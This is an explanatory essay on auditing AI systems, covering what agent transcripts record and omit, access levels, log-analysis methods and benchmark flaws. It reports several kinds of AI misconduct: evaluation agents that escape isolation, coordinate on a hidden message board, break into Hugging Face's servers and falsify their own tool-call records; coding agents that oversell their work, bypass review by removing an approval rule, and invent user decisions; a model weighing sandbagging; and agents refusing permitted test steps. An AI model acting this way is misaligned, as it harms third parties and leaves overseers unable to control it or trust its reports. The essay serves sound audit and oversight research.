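# What an audit of an AI system should examine beyond its logged transcripts

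## What does a transcript record, and what lies outside it?

In an audit of an AI system, people assess the system against a stated question or standard and report their findings and methods. The system may be a language model alone, or a model together with the software, settings and organisation around it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific criteria, and adds that norms for such audits are not yet well established. For the most capable systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding definition, in which independent third parties use deep and secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

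Much of the evidence in current audits comes from transcripts. A transcript is the record of one run of an AI system: the instructions, the model's outputs, its calls to outside tools, the results of those calls and sometimes the model's written reasoning. It shows how the system reached a result as well as the result itself. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators need transcripts, but they do not claim that transcripts are sufficient. An auditor who has read every transcript a system ever produced may still lack information about it.

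### How an agent run produces its record

The question matters most for agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search, a code interpreter or a booking system. The model itself only takes in and produces text (or images). The surrounding software that makes it an agent, called the scaffold, does everything else. It supplies the prompts, tools and memory, and runs the loop that returns results to the model.

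When an agent books flights for an airline's customers, the scaffold first assembles a prompt from the customer's request, a description of each tool and the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that the developer or deployer gives the model before any user input. The model responds with a completion. This often opens with a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, and may end with a tool call, such as a structured request to search for flights on a certain date. The scaffold runs the search and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop repeats until it reaches a stop condition: the model marks the task as finished, or the run hits a limit on steps, time or cost. In a test, a grader then scores what the agent submitted.

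Kirgis and colleagues divide the record of such a run into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, execution is the loop, and outputs are the submission and the grading that judges it. Different components produce the different pieces:

| Part | What the record can hold | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instructions and constraints | The benchmark in a test, the user in a live service |
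| Inputs | Tools, planning modules, stop conditions | The scaffold |
| Inputs | System prompt | The developer or deployer |
| Execution | Completions, chain of thought, tool calls | The model |
| Execution | Tool results, error messages, changes in the environment | The tools and the environment, by way of the scaffold |
| Outputs | Final submission | The model |
| Outputs | The grader's input, rubric and decision | The benchmark |

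The text that reached the model may have come from several parties, because benchmarks often ship with their own scaffold and model providers build tool calling into the format of their interfaces. Kirgis and colleagues warn that reconstructing that text exactly can be hard. Runs also range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps with sub-agents and parallel branches. The grader is another source of error, because language-model judges give varying verdicts and rigid matching rules reject good answers. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise logging the grader's input, rubric and decision next to the submission.

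How much of the record an auditor needs depends on the question. The record of the execution loop may be enough to show whether an agent ever took an action that demonstrates some capability. The auditor also needs the full instructions to decide whether the agent cheated the scoring, since a shortcut is only cheating if the task ruled it out.

### Transcripts, logs and configuration

People in this field use "transcript" and "log" loosely. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats "transcript", "trace" and "trajectory" as synonyms for the complete record of one attempt at a task. Kirgis and colleagues use "log analysis" largely to mean reading transcripts and the grading attached to them. It helps to reserve "logs" for all the records that computers keep automatically while a system runs, including transcripts and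 the records of servers, networks and the companies that provide tools.

Even within a single log file, someone who reads only the messages can miss much of what was recorded about a run. *inspect_ai.log*, the UK AI Security Institute's reference page for the open-source evaluation framework Inspect, lists the message history as one field among dozens. Others hold the settings for text generation, the specification of the sandbox (the sealed-off environment where the agent's commands run), the version of every software package, and the exact revision of the evaluation code, with a flag for uncommitted changes. There are also fields for limits on tokens, time and cost, for any use of a fallback model, and for changes an operator made to the settings during the run.

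Most of those fields describe configuration, the settings in effect during a run: model version, system prompt, permissions, network access, safeguards, sampling (how the software picks each next word from the model's probabilities) and routing (which model handles a request). The system prompt belongs in the transcript because it reaches the model as text, but the other settings don't have to appear there.

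Even in a log this full, Inspect by default keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. For the remaining calls, the reader has only the framework's own rendering of the exchange, unless the evaluator chose to log all the raw data. Live services may store even less. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that a deployer, the organisation that operates a system and serves it to users, can in principle see all of an agent's inputs but may choose not to store them, out of respect for users' privacy.

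### Two systems, one transcript

Anthropic's guide separates the transcript from the outcome, which it defines as the final state of the environment. In its example, a flight-booking agent ends a session by telling the customer the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

Suppose two airlines run the same model with the same prompt. Both agents receive the same request, send the same call to a booking tool, get the same confirmation and close with the same message. At the first airline, the tool writes a reservation to the database. At the second, an engineer left the tool in test mode, so it returns a confirmation without writing anything. The two transcripts are identical, but the second airline's passenger has no reservation. To find the difference, an auditor has to check the database or the tool's code.

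### What lies outside the record

A transcript leaves out several things besides tool code, and the largest is probably training. Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, before a run begins. The transcript contains neither the training data nor the reward signals, the scores used to reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, name several ways in which training can predispose an agent to fail: poisoned or unrepresentative data, users who rate agreeable answers above correct ones, and learning methods with unintended side effects. An auditor can see from a transcript that an answer is flattering, but it is much harder to tell from the text whether the flattery comes from user ratings, the choice of training method or the way the customer phrased the question.

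When an agent uses a tool, the transcript records the call and the reply but not what happened in between. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that looks up a shopper's order history before giving advice. Sometimes a rate limit, a cap on how often software may query a service, blocks the lookup, and the agent falls back on generic advice. If the tool returned an error message, a reader will find the cause. If it returned an empty list, the transcript looks the same as one for a shopper who has never ordered anything. An agent may also hold far more privileges on a user's machine than its task requires, and if it never uses them, its actions won't show that it has them.

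Many systems place filters before or after the model, and an outside reader may be unable to tell from a transcript whether a filter or the model refused a request. Developers also adjust models and the software around them over time, and users change their habits, so a conclusion that was accurate when the auditors reached it may mislead within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

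Agents also interact with other systems, and Chan and colleagues compare what different parties can see of these interactions. The deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, while a tool's provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. The deployer's logs are therefore better for studying how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, but the provider's logs may reveal more about what the tool did next. Some problems don't appear in either set of logs alone. One agent that quickly moves money between accounts may be harmless, but many doing so at once could overload a market or a server. Agents can also start other agents, and when Chan and colleagues wrote, they knew of no method for determining when an agent had done so.

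Last, a transcript does not record consequences that appear after the session ends. Chan and colleagues imagine a company that uses an agent to find good employees over the long term. The agent screens applications, conducts interviews, makes the hiring decisions and reviews how the new staff perform. Each transcript could look reasonable, yet a bias in the agent's choices might become visible only after years or in a comparison across many companies that use such agents. To trace this harm, investigators may need logs kept long after the agent stops running, and they may have to combine the logs of several agents if one took over another's work.

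Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of treating a part as the whole an "abstraction error". In their account, risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and even a rigorous evaluation of one component cannot settle claims about all of them.

### Kinds of access

What an auditor can examine depends on the access the developer grants. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing, and Casper and colleagues adapted them to AI. With black-box access, an auditor can only design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, its internal activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter its output), and fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access is anything in between,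 such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. With what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, an auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights.

Outside-the-box access lets auditors see what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. How much they learn from this access varies widely, since a developer might provide a short summary sheet or the complete documentation of training and testing. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors interview staff and read governance records.

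These kinds of access do not form a single ranking with outside-the-box access at the top. An auditor who has the weights still cannot see the training data, and having the training data does not let an auditor query the model. Transcripts that a developer supplies from its own tests or customers are closer to outside-the-box material than to the results of black-box queries. They contain inputs and outputs, as query results do, but the auditor did not choose the inputs, and the developer decided which runs to share. People who want more scrutiny and people who fear leaks disagree about how much access auditors should have and under what protections.

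### Three purposes of an audit

The same gap in the record can be trivial for one audit and fatal for another, depending on what the audit is for.

When an audit measures what a system can do, the conditions of the test matter as much as the transcript. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of an agent that is cut off partway through a simulated cyberattack by a cap on tokens, the units of text a model processes. The same transcript can be used to support different claims. Because of the cap, the score is not a valid measure of the agent's general capacity for such attacks. It is a sound measure of how that particular model performs with that scaffold and budget, though how well the result carries over to real use remains an open question.

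Before a release, auditors assess whether the system is safe enough for its developer's intended use. A few confirmed cases of a dangerous action, such as a coding agent deleting a database, may be enough for an auditor to raise the alarm. Such cases are rare and easy to check by hand, so Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to concentrate on not missing any. Brundage and colleagues look beyond the agent's behaviour to include deliberate misuse, the company's information security and social effects such as addiction. They also include systems that a company uses only internally. Their scope covers theft of a model's weights, which can happen without leaving a trace in any transcript.

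An audit may also follow a serious incident, to explain what happened. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into system factors (training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, the scaffold), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information available) and cognitive errors (failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts). Cognitive errors lead most directly to the harm, and the other factors give rise to them. If an agent sends a user's private data to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions to do so, a full transcript would contain the page's text and the tool call that sent the data. It would not show that the scaffold lacked a check that should have screened the page, and that gap may be the root cause, the factor without which the failure would not have occurred. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues ask developers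 and deployers to keep system documentation and information about tools available to investigators, along with the activity logs.

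## What do transcripts reveal that test scores miss?

A transcript may not show the root cause of a failure, but it can still contain far more than evaluators usually publish about a run. Most agent benchmarks check only whether the final result matches the expected one, then average the passes and failures into a score. Companies, funders and governments rely on these scores to decide which agents to release, fund or deploy. Kirgis and colleagues point out that these decisions assume that the score reflects a real capability, that the capability will carry over to actual work, and that an agent which has it will use it safely. A pass rate cannot confirm any of these assumptions, so to test them evaluators have to look at what the agent did on the way to its answer.

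### How scores go wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of transcripts from public benchmarks and compared the problems they found with those in reports by evaluation organisations.

Some scores overstate what an agent can do, and others understate it. On SWE-Bench, where agents must fix bugs in real software projects, some agents found the programmers' later fix in the project's version history and used it. The benchmark counted this as debugging. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, evaluators underestimated the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% because the tolerances for numerical answers were too strict.

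Other scores measure a capability accurately but predict little about its use. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, found that maintainers of the projects in SWE-Bench would reject nearly half of the solutions that pass the benchmark's tests. Many of these solutions were hard to read or ignored the project's coding standards. This evidence comes from the code that agents submitted, so it supports reading outputs closely more than reading every step.

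To detect the third threat, a correct outcome that hides harmful steps, an evaluator needs to see the steps. In one test, web agents managed code repositories and online shops under a written safety policy. The agents broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully, for example by going ahead without required input from the user. An evaluator who saw only the success rate would have no reason to suspect these violations.

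### The airline test

Kirgis and colleagues examine one benchmark in detail, Sierra's tau-Bench Airline. The agent acts as a customer-service representative. It talks to a customer simulated by another language model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a policy document. The benchmark has 50 tasks, and the case study covers 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

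The usual measure on this benchmark is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over the tasks. It is stricter than an ordinary success rate because an airline has little use for an agent that gets cancellations right most of the time. Evaluators run task *i* a number of times, *n*, and count the successes, *c*. They then work out what fraction of all possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes, and average over the *T* tasks:

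$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k}$$

With k = 5, an agent that succeeds in nine of ten runs scores 126/252, or 0.5, on that task, and one that succeeds in only four scores zero.

The 13 models had an average pass^5 of 20.8%. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that agents almost never solved certain tasks, and that more capable models did worse on some of them, which would be strange if the tasks were merely hard. For each failed run, they gave two language models the prompt, the transcript, the agent's submission and the answer key, and asked whether the benchmark was at fault. They then checked all 50 tasks by hand and found errors in 25. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's written policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a ticket that could not be cancelled under the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated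 customer, and eight had faults in the database, the tools or the grading. Once they removed these 25 tasks, average pass^5 rose to 40.0%.

Pass^5 is an average over tasks, so the two figures imply that agents averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed half, which fits the diagnosis of broken tasks. But the rubric covered only failed runs, so it could uncover faults that lowered agents' scores but not faults that inflated them. The list of errors also depends partly on judgement. An Amazon team that reviewed the same benchmark flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

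The second finding is that agents with similar test scores can differ in how often they give in to pressure from customers. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to push for something the policy forbids. A model judge (a language model that grades transcripts) identified the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An improper refund would normally lower the score too, but the score doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. Wrongly refusing a request annoys a customer, while giving in to persistence will lose the airline money as soon as customers notice. Thirteen tasks are too few to fix the ratio precisely, but they are enough to show a difference an airline would care about.

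### How to analyse transcripts

The method behind these findings takes more work than just reading the logs. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) explain it with a worked example in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They tested models on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must find a hidden string of text. They ran each challenge ten times, and the scores were unexpectedly low.

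An analyst first decides what question the analysis should answer. The question can be broad at this stage, and here it was whether the evaluation had worked as intended. The purpose determines which mistakes matter. For example, an analyst who wants to link a behaviour to success or failure has to worry about both false alarms and misses, because either will bias the estimate.

The next step is to check that the record is complete enough to answer the question. Kirgis and colleagues say the most common obstacle is missing context, such as instructions or outcomes. Dubois and colleagues discard incomplete runs and sometimes add material that the transcripts lack, such as the official solution to a task, which helps a reader recognise cheating.

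Somebody then has to read the transcripts, and Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling both passes and failures, along with runs that nearly hit a limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. In the Cybench transcripts, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught a few of these cases but missed others, because the models worded their refusals differently.

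That reading informs a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript contains the behaviour. Dubois and colleagues defined four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). A model judge applies the rubric to every transcript. It should explain its reasoning before giving a verdict and cite the passages it relies on, since judges sometimes report content that isn't there. Early versions of this judge sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the transcript.

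Before anyone relies on the judge, people label a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with its verdicts. The sample should be separate from the transcripts used to write the rubric, and the labellers should ideally not know the judge's verdicts. The sample also has to include transcripts that the judge did not flag, so that the comparison can reveal cases it missed. Those misses matter most when a search finds nothing. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. For refusals, the F1 score was 0.998 on 400 samples. This was a very favourable case, because a refusal is fairly easy to recognise and a single researcher supplied the labels. For matters such as tone or harmfulness, Dubois and colleagues advise using several labellers,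 who will often disagree.

Finally, the analyst compares the labels with the outcomes. If nearly all attempts to cheat occur in runs that failed anyway, cheating has not inflated the score by much. Kirgis and colleagues suggest calculating a risk ratio, which is the success rate in runs with the behaviour divided by the rate in runs without it. They warn against inferring causation from this ratio without an experiment.

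Well-labelled transcripts are scarce. METR (2025) released MALT, a set of 10,919 labelled transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, because there was no public collection of confirmed incidents in realistic settings for testing monitoring tools.

### A leaked answer and a wrong credit card

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the largest exercise of this kind among agent leaderboards, began as an attempt to standardise scores. The researchers ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in total, at a cost of about $40,000. They then examined runs from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that uses language models to apply rubrics to transcripts.

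One of these was tau-Bench Airline. Its official code includes a "few-shot" scaffold, which shows the model worked examples before the task begins. The analysis revealed that these examples included tasks from the benchmark itself. Kapoor and colleagues threw out every result from that scaffold, though they had already paid for the runs. Such a leak raises scores but can't be detected from the scores alone. Because the flaw was in the benchmark's own repository, it could have affected other evaluators' results too.

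In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of research errands on the web, an agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. Some agents also took costly wrong actions, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card. A web benchmark typically scores such an action zero, the same as declining to answer.

Kapoor and colleagues also counted more ordinary problems in 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. Some of these agents would have failed anyway, so the figure does not measure how far the scores are off. Agents that took explicit steps to check their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may well help, but easier tasks may also be easier to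 check.

### Coding agents at work

Work done outside a benchmark often has no score. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix something, nobody grades the session, and the programmer may read only the agent's own summary of it.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers 8,600 such sessions. Some came from Transluce's own staff and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents. Transluce looked for two behaviours by the agent. "Overselling" means leading the user to believe the work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by disabling a test. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

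| Sessions | Behaviour | Any case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| *SWE-chat* | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce staff | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce staff | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case, a project's settings required a reviewer's approval before new code could enter the main version. The agent removed the requirement, merged its code and put the requirement back. Anyone who inspected the settings afterward would have found them in order, so the evidence that the agent avoided review is the sequence of actions in the transcript. In another severe case, a planning tool meant to collect the user's decisions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each, recorded them in a file for other agents to follow, and presented them to the user as the user's own.

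The severe cases got the most checking. Transluce refined its rubrics on 100 random sessions and compared the judge's verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. A second model then argued the agent's side in every case the judge had called severe, and could overturn the verdict. The much higher rates for any overselling or evasion include verdicts that did not get this second review, so they deserve less weight.

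None of the rates transfers easily to other users. Almost half of the severe evasion cases in *SWE-chat* came from one person's sessions, possibly because that person had written detailed review rules that the agents could break. Many sessions have no review step to evade. Developers also chose different models for different jobs, and Transluce warns against using the data to rank models. The judges also had trouble assessing omissions. A judge must check the entire transcript to establish that an agent never started a required review, and without the full codebase, Transluce could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered.

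### Objections

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections to their position. Their replies hold up to different degrees.

Critics may say that evaluators should instead build better benchmarks, with correct answer keys and no shortcuts. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find, and the agents that searched version histories support this. But many of the faults in tau-Bench Airline were contradictions between documents, which a careful reviewer could in principle have found before any agent ran. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, an automated auditing tool. In a test with a single model on one scientific benchmark, BenchGuard found 83.3% of the flaws without full transcripts and 91.7% with them. Full transcripts helped, but most of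 the flaws could be found without them, so broken tasks are the weakest reason to call transcript analysis necessary.

Transcripts can reveal shortcuts that test scores miss. Mohl and colleagues found a CORE-Bench task that told the agent to run three scripts and report the label of a line in the resulting plot. The agent opened the plotting script and read the label there. Its answer was correct, so only the record of its actions shows that it never ran the experiment.

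Others hold that outcomes are what count, because an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded, and evaluators can write separate tests for dangerous behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not recur in a different scaffold or environment. This seems right about prediction. The critics have a point about safety, since an evaluator could measure whether an agent yields to pressure by testing it with insistent customers and scoring the outcome. But evaluators must first think of such a test, and they can get ideas from existing transcripts. They can also find conduct in transcripts that didn't change the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately underperforming on a capability test, then answered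 honestly. No outcome measure would distinguish that run from one in which the model never considered underperforming.

The most practical objection to using language models as judges is that a model too unreliable to trust as an agent may also be too unreliable to trust as a grader, so its grades would need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They also argue that reading existing runs closely yields more information than paying for additional ones.

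The study's figures support only part of this. On the airline tasks, GPT-5 as judge had a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.66, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.96 and 0.73. Both models missed few errors but raised many false alarms. If Kirgis and colleagues had accepted GPT-5's verdicts without checking, they would have reported errors in 35 tasks instead of 25.

Mohl and colleagues gave judges a harder test. They wrote rubrics for four kinds of benchmark flaw, froze them, and compared the judges' verdicts with those of human graders on held-out tasks. F1 scores ranged from 0.74, for GPT-5.4 detecting guessable answers, down to 0.14, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 detecting broken tools. The judges often lacked context. For example, CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software packages uninstalled because setting them up is part of the task, and a judge without that information flags the environment as faulty.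 Mohl and colleagues had not tuned their judges heavily and regard the results as a reasonable lower bound. On the other hand, their graders could see the judge's output while labelling these transcripts, which may have inflated the agreement.

On this evidence, a model judge is useful for deciding which transcripts people should read. It isn't yet reliable enough for an auditor to publish its estimate of how often a behaviour occurs without checking it, unless the behaviour is as plain as a refusal and the judge has been validated.

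The work on judges also helps explain why Kirgis and colleagues call log analysis necessary but not sufficient. Mohl and colleagues note that a judge cannot find a flaw that never shows up in the transcript, such as a fault in the scoring function or the test environment. Even in the airline study, the judges needed the answer key, which the agents never saw.

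## Can the records be trusted to be complete and true?

When a model judge misreads a transcript, a person can catch the mistake by checking the text, but only if the transcript is a reliable record of the run. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems, and nearly a hundred of them falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### The attack on Hugging Face

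OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the benchmark it used, ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to obtain a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes without direct internet access. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work to see what the models could do without them.

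Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

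Many of the tasks had no solution; ExploitGym's developers put the share at 30–40%. In its technical report, OpenAI counts 198 of the 898 tasks as never solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from this group. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They noticed traces of other agents in an internal service that supplied software packages to all the sandboxes, and began leaving messages there. Agents had used similar message boards during training since May.

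Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. They shared discoveries, assigned each other work and vetoed each other's plans. Within hours they had found a way to compute the flags without solving the tasks. They held back from submitting them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, but the mistake gave hundreds of agents a reason to study the scorer and how they might change their own transcripts.

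The attack grew out of this work. The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about how the scorer worked. On July 10 one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. A day later agents were running commands on the company's production servers, and about 700 eventually joined in. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied private data and source code. Many wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task, but few held back. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried. Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

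OpenAI had received warnings. On June 27 its security staff linked unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. It then made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first made the later break-in public on July 16, when the company did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence until July 20 that its own agents might be responsible.

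### Which transcripts did the investigators see?

OpenAI held nearly all the evidence, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves. On their first visit, at the end of July, they received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. OpenAI chose them by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. OpenAI also supplied a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The investigators sorted the entries into about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages.

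The two sources could be checked against each other. Some agent must have posted each message, so a complete set of transcripts should include the action that posted it. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had posted them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

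A set of transcripts that OpenAI assembled to study the attack contained less than a third of it. This doesn't imply bad faith, since a search for known intrusion steps will find agents that took those steps and will probably miss others that planned, advised or assigned work. But the selection did affect what the investigators understood. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in a joint project. With more transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated hundreds of others. They also learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying tool calls.

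For the last visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It supplied the 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from both models, dated July 7 to July 13, that contained the board's address. This brought the total to about 1,300. With this rule, nobody had to judge which runs were relevant, and an outsider can tell exactly what it leaves out.

The investigators then drew a new sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and six more to an agent but not to a specific action, and could not explain the last one. From this they estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. But the sample is small. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97% for the share of messages traceable to an exact action, and starts at about 94.5% for the share traceable to at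 least an agent, so "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports.

The estimates also apply only to what passed through the main board. Both the search rule and the sample of messages would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. Agents had also set up a different board about five hours before the main one, and some exchanged files through outside services or through datasets on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the messages sent through the package service. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it closely. They have no percentage for channels outside that service, though scans of the transcripts suggest those channels carried a small minority of the traffic.

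A small share of messages can also contain a large share of the important events. One percent of 63,000 messages is 630, and a single message was enough to pass on the stolen credentials.

Finally, a sample of surviving messages cannot reveal deleted ones. Agents had administrator rights over the machines that ran the board by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it. To detect deletions, an investigator would have to start with the posting actions in the transcripts and check whether each message was on the board. Wijk and colleagues built a list of messages from the transcripts for another purpose. It had about 110,000 entries, far more than the board held, and they attributed the surplus to duplicates and failed posts. Deleted messages would also add to that surplus. The investigators searched the transcripts for deletions too, found attempts but no successes, and think it unlikely that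 agents changed the board in any way that matters.

### Missing pieces

Most of the transcripts were missing small parts, often by accident. The virtual computers that agents worked on sometimes reset, which erased an agent's recent activity from the transcript and from its memory but left its messages on the board. Two of the sampled messages came from a stretch lost this way. The agent that wrote them later noted in its reasoning that it had found messages from itself that it didn't remember sending. Other transcripts ended early. A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, is that they erased 3–4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the tracing test.

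Other events may never have entered a transcript. One of the sampled messages appeared about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended, because the agent had started a background program that kept posting on its own. Any agent that can run code can leave such a gap in the record, and better storage of transcripts would not close it.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which is a serious problem when investigators need to know which of 1,200 agents did something first. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. It did retrieve 20 exact timestamps on request, so at least some of the information existed. Agents often saw the real time during a run, for instance when they asked the computer for the date, so the investigators estimated the rest by interpolating between those moments. To test the method,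 they hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% fell within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is a weak check on stretches that have few of them. At one point a falsified tool call seemed to predate the message board. The investigators now suspect a wrong time, a transcript in the wrong order or a false alarm.

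### Falsified tool calls

Agents tampered with tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. Where they did, the transcript shows output that the command did not produce, or a command that never ran. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST", and the agent's next lines of reasoning were excited. Every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test of this kind. They found no agent that had used the technique to fake a success or hide a long series of actions. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and when they gave a reason, it was to trick the automated scorer rather than people.

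The 7% figure is a minimum. An earlier search for deception in the transcripts missed all the falsified calls. The later search, specifically for tampering, missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence, including one by the agent that founded the board.

Subtler falsification might leave no sign in a transcript. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because a forgery that erases its own traces takes far more skill than a crude test, and they would expect to have seen attempts of intermediate skill as well. Their argument is reasonable, since the agents discussed their methods openly on the board and the known techniques required preparation that was visible in the transcript. A careful reader could therefore find the point after which a transcript stops being reliable. But the argument relies on the same records that may have been falsified,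 and the investigators say they did not thoroughly search the board for reports of a successful forgery.

Agents also tried to delete earlier entries from their transcripts. The investigators saw no attempt succeed through July 13, the last day they had agreed to cover. Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems the following week, and the investigators can't rule out that some deleted entries then.

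OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. But Wijk and colleagues, who had not seen that report before they published, describe altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both accounts could be true if the monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI was describing other runs. An auditor would need to know which file each party had examined, and this isn't clear from either report.

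### Records kept elsewhere

An auditor cannot tell from a transcript alone whether it is complete and true. Detecting each kind of omission or error requires comparing the transcript with a different record.

| Fault | Record to compare with the transcript | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| An accident erased part of it | Server logs from the machine the agent worked on | The machine was active while the transcript is blank |
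| Nobody recorded the event | Network logs and the tool provider's logs | Traffic or requests that match no tool call |
| The party under audit chose which transcripts to supply | Logs of a shared service or of a third party | Activity by agents whose transcripts are absent |
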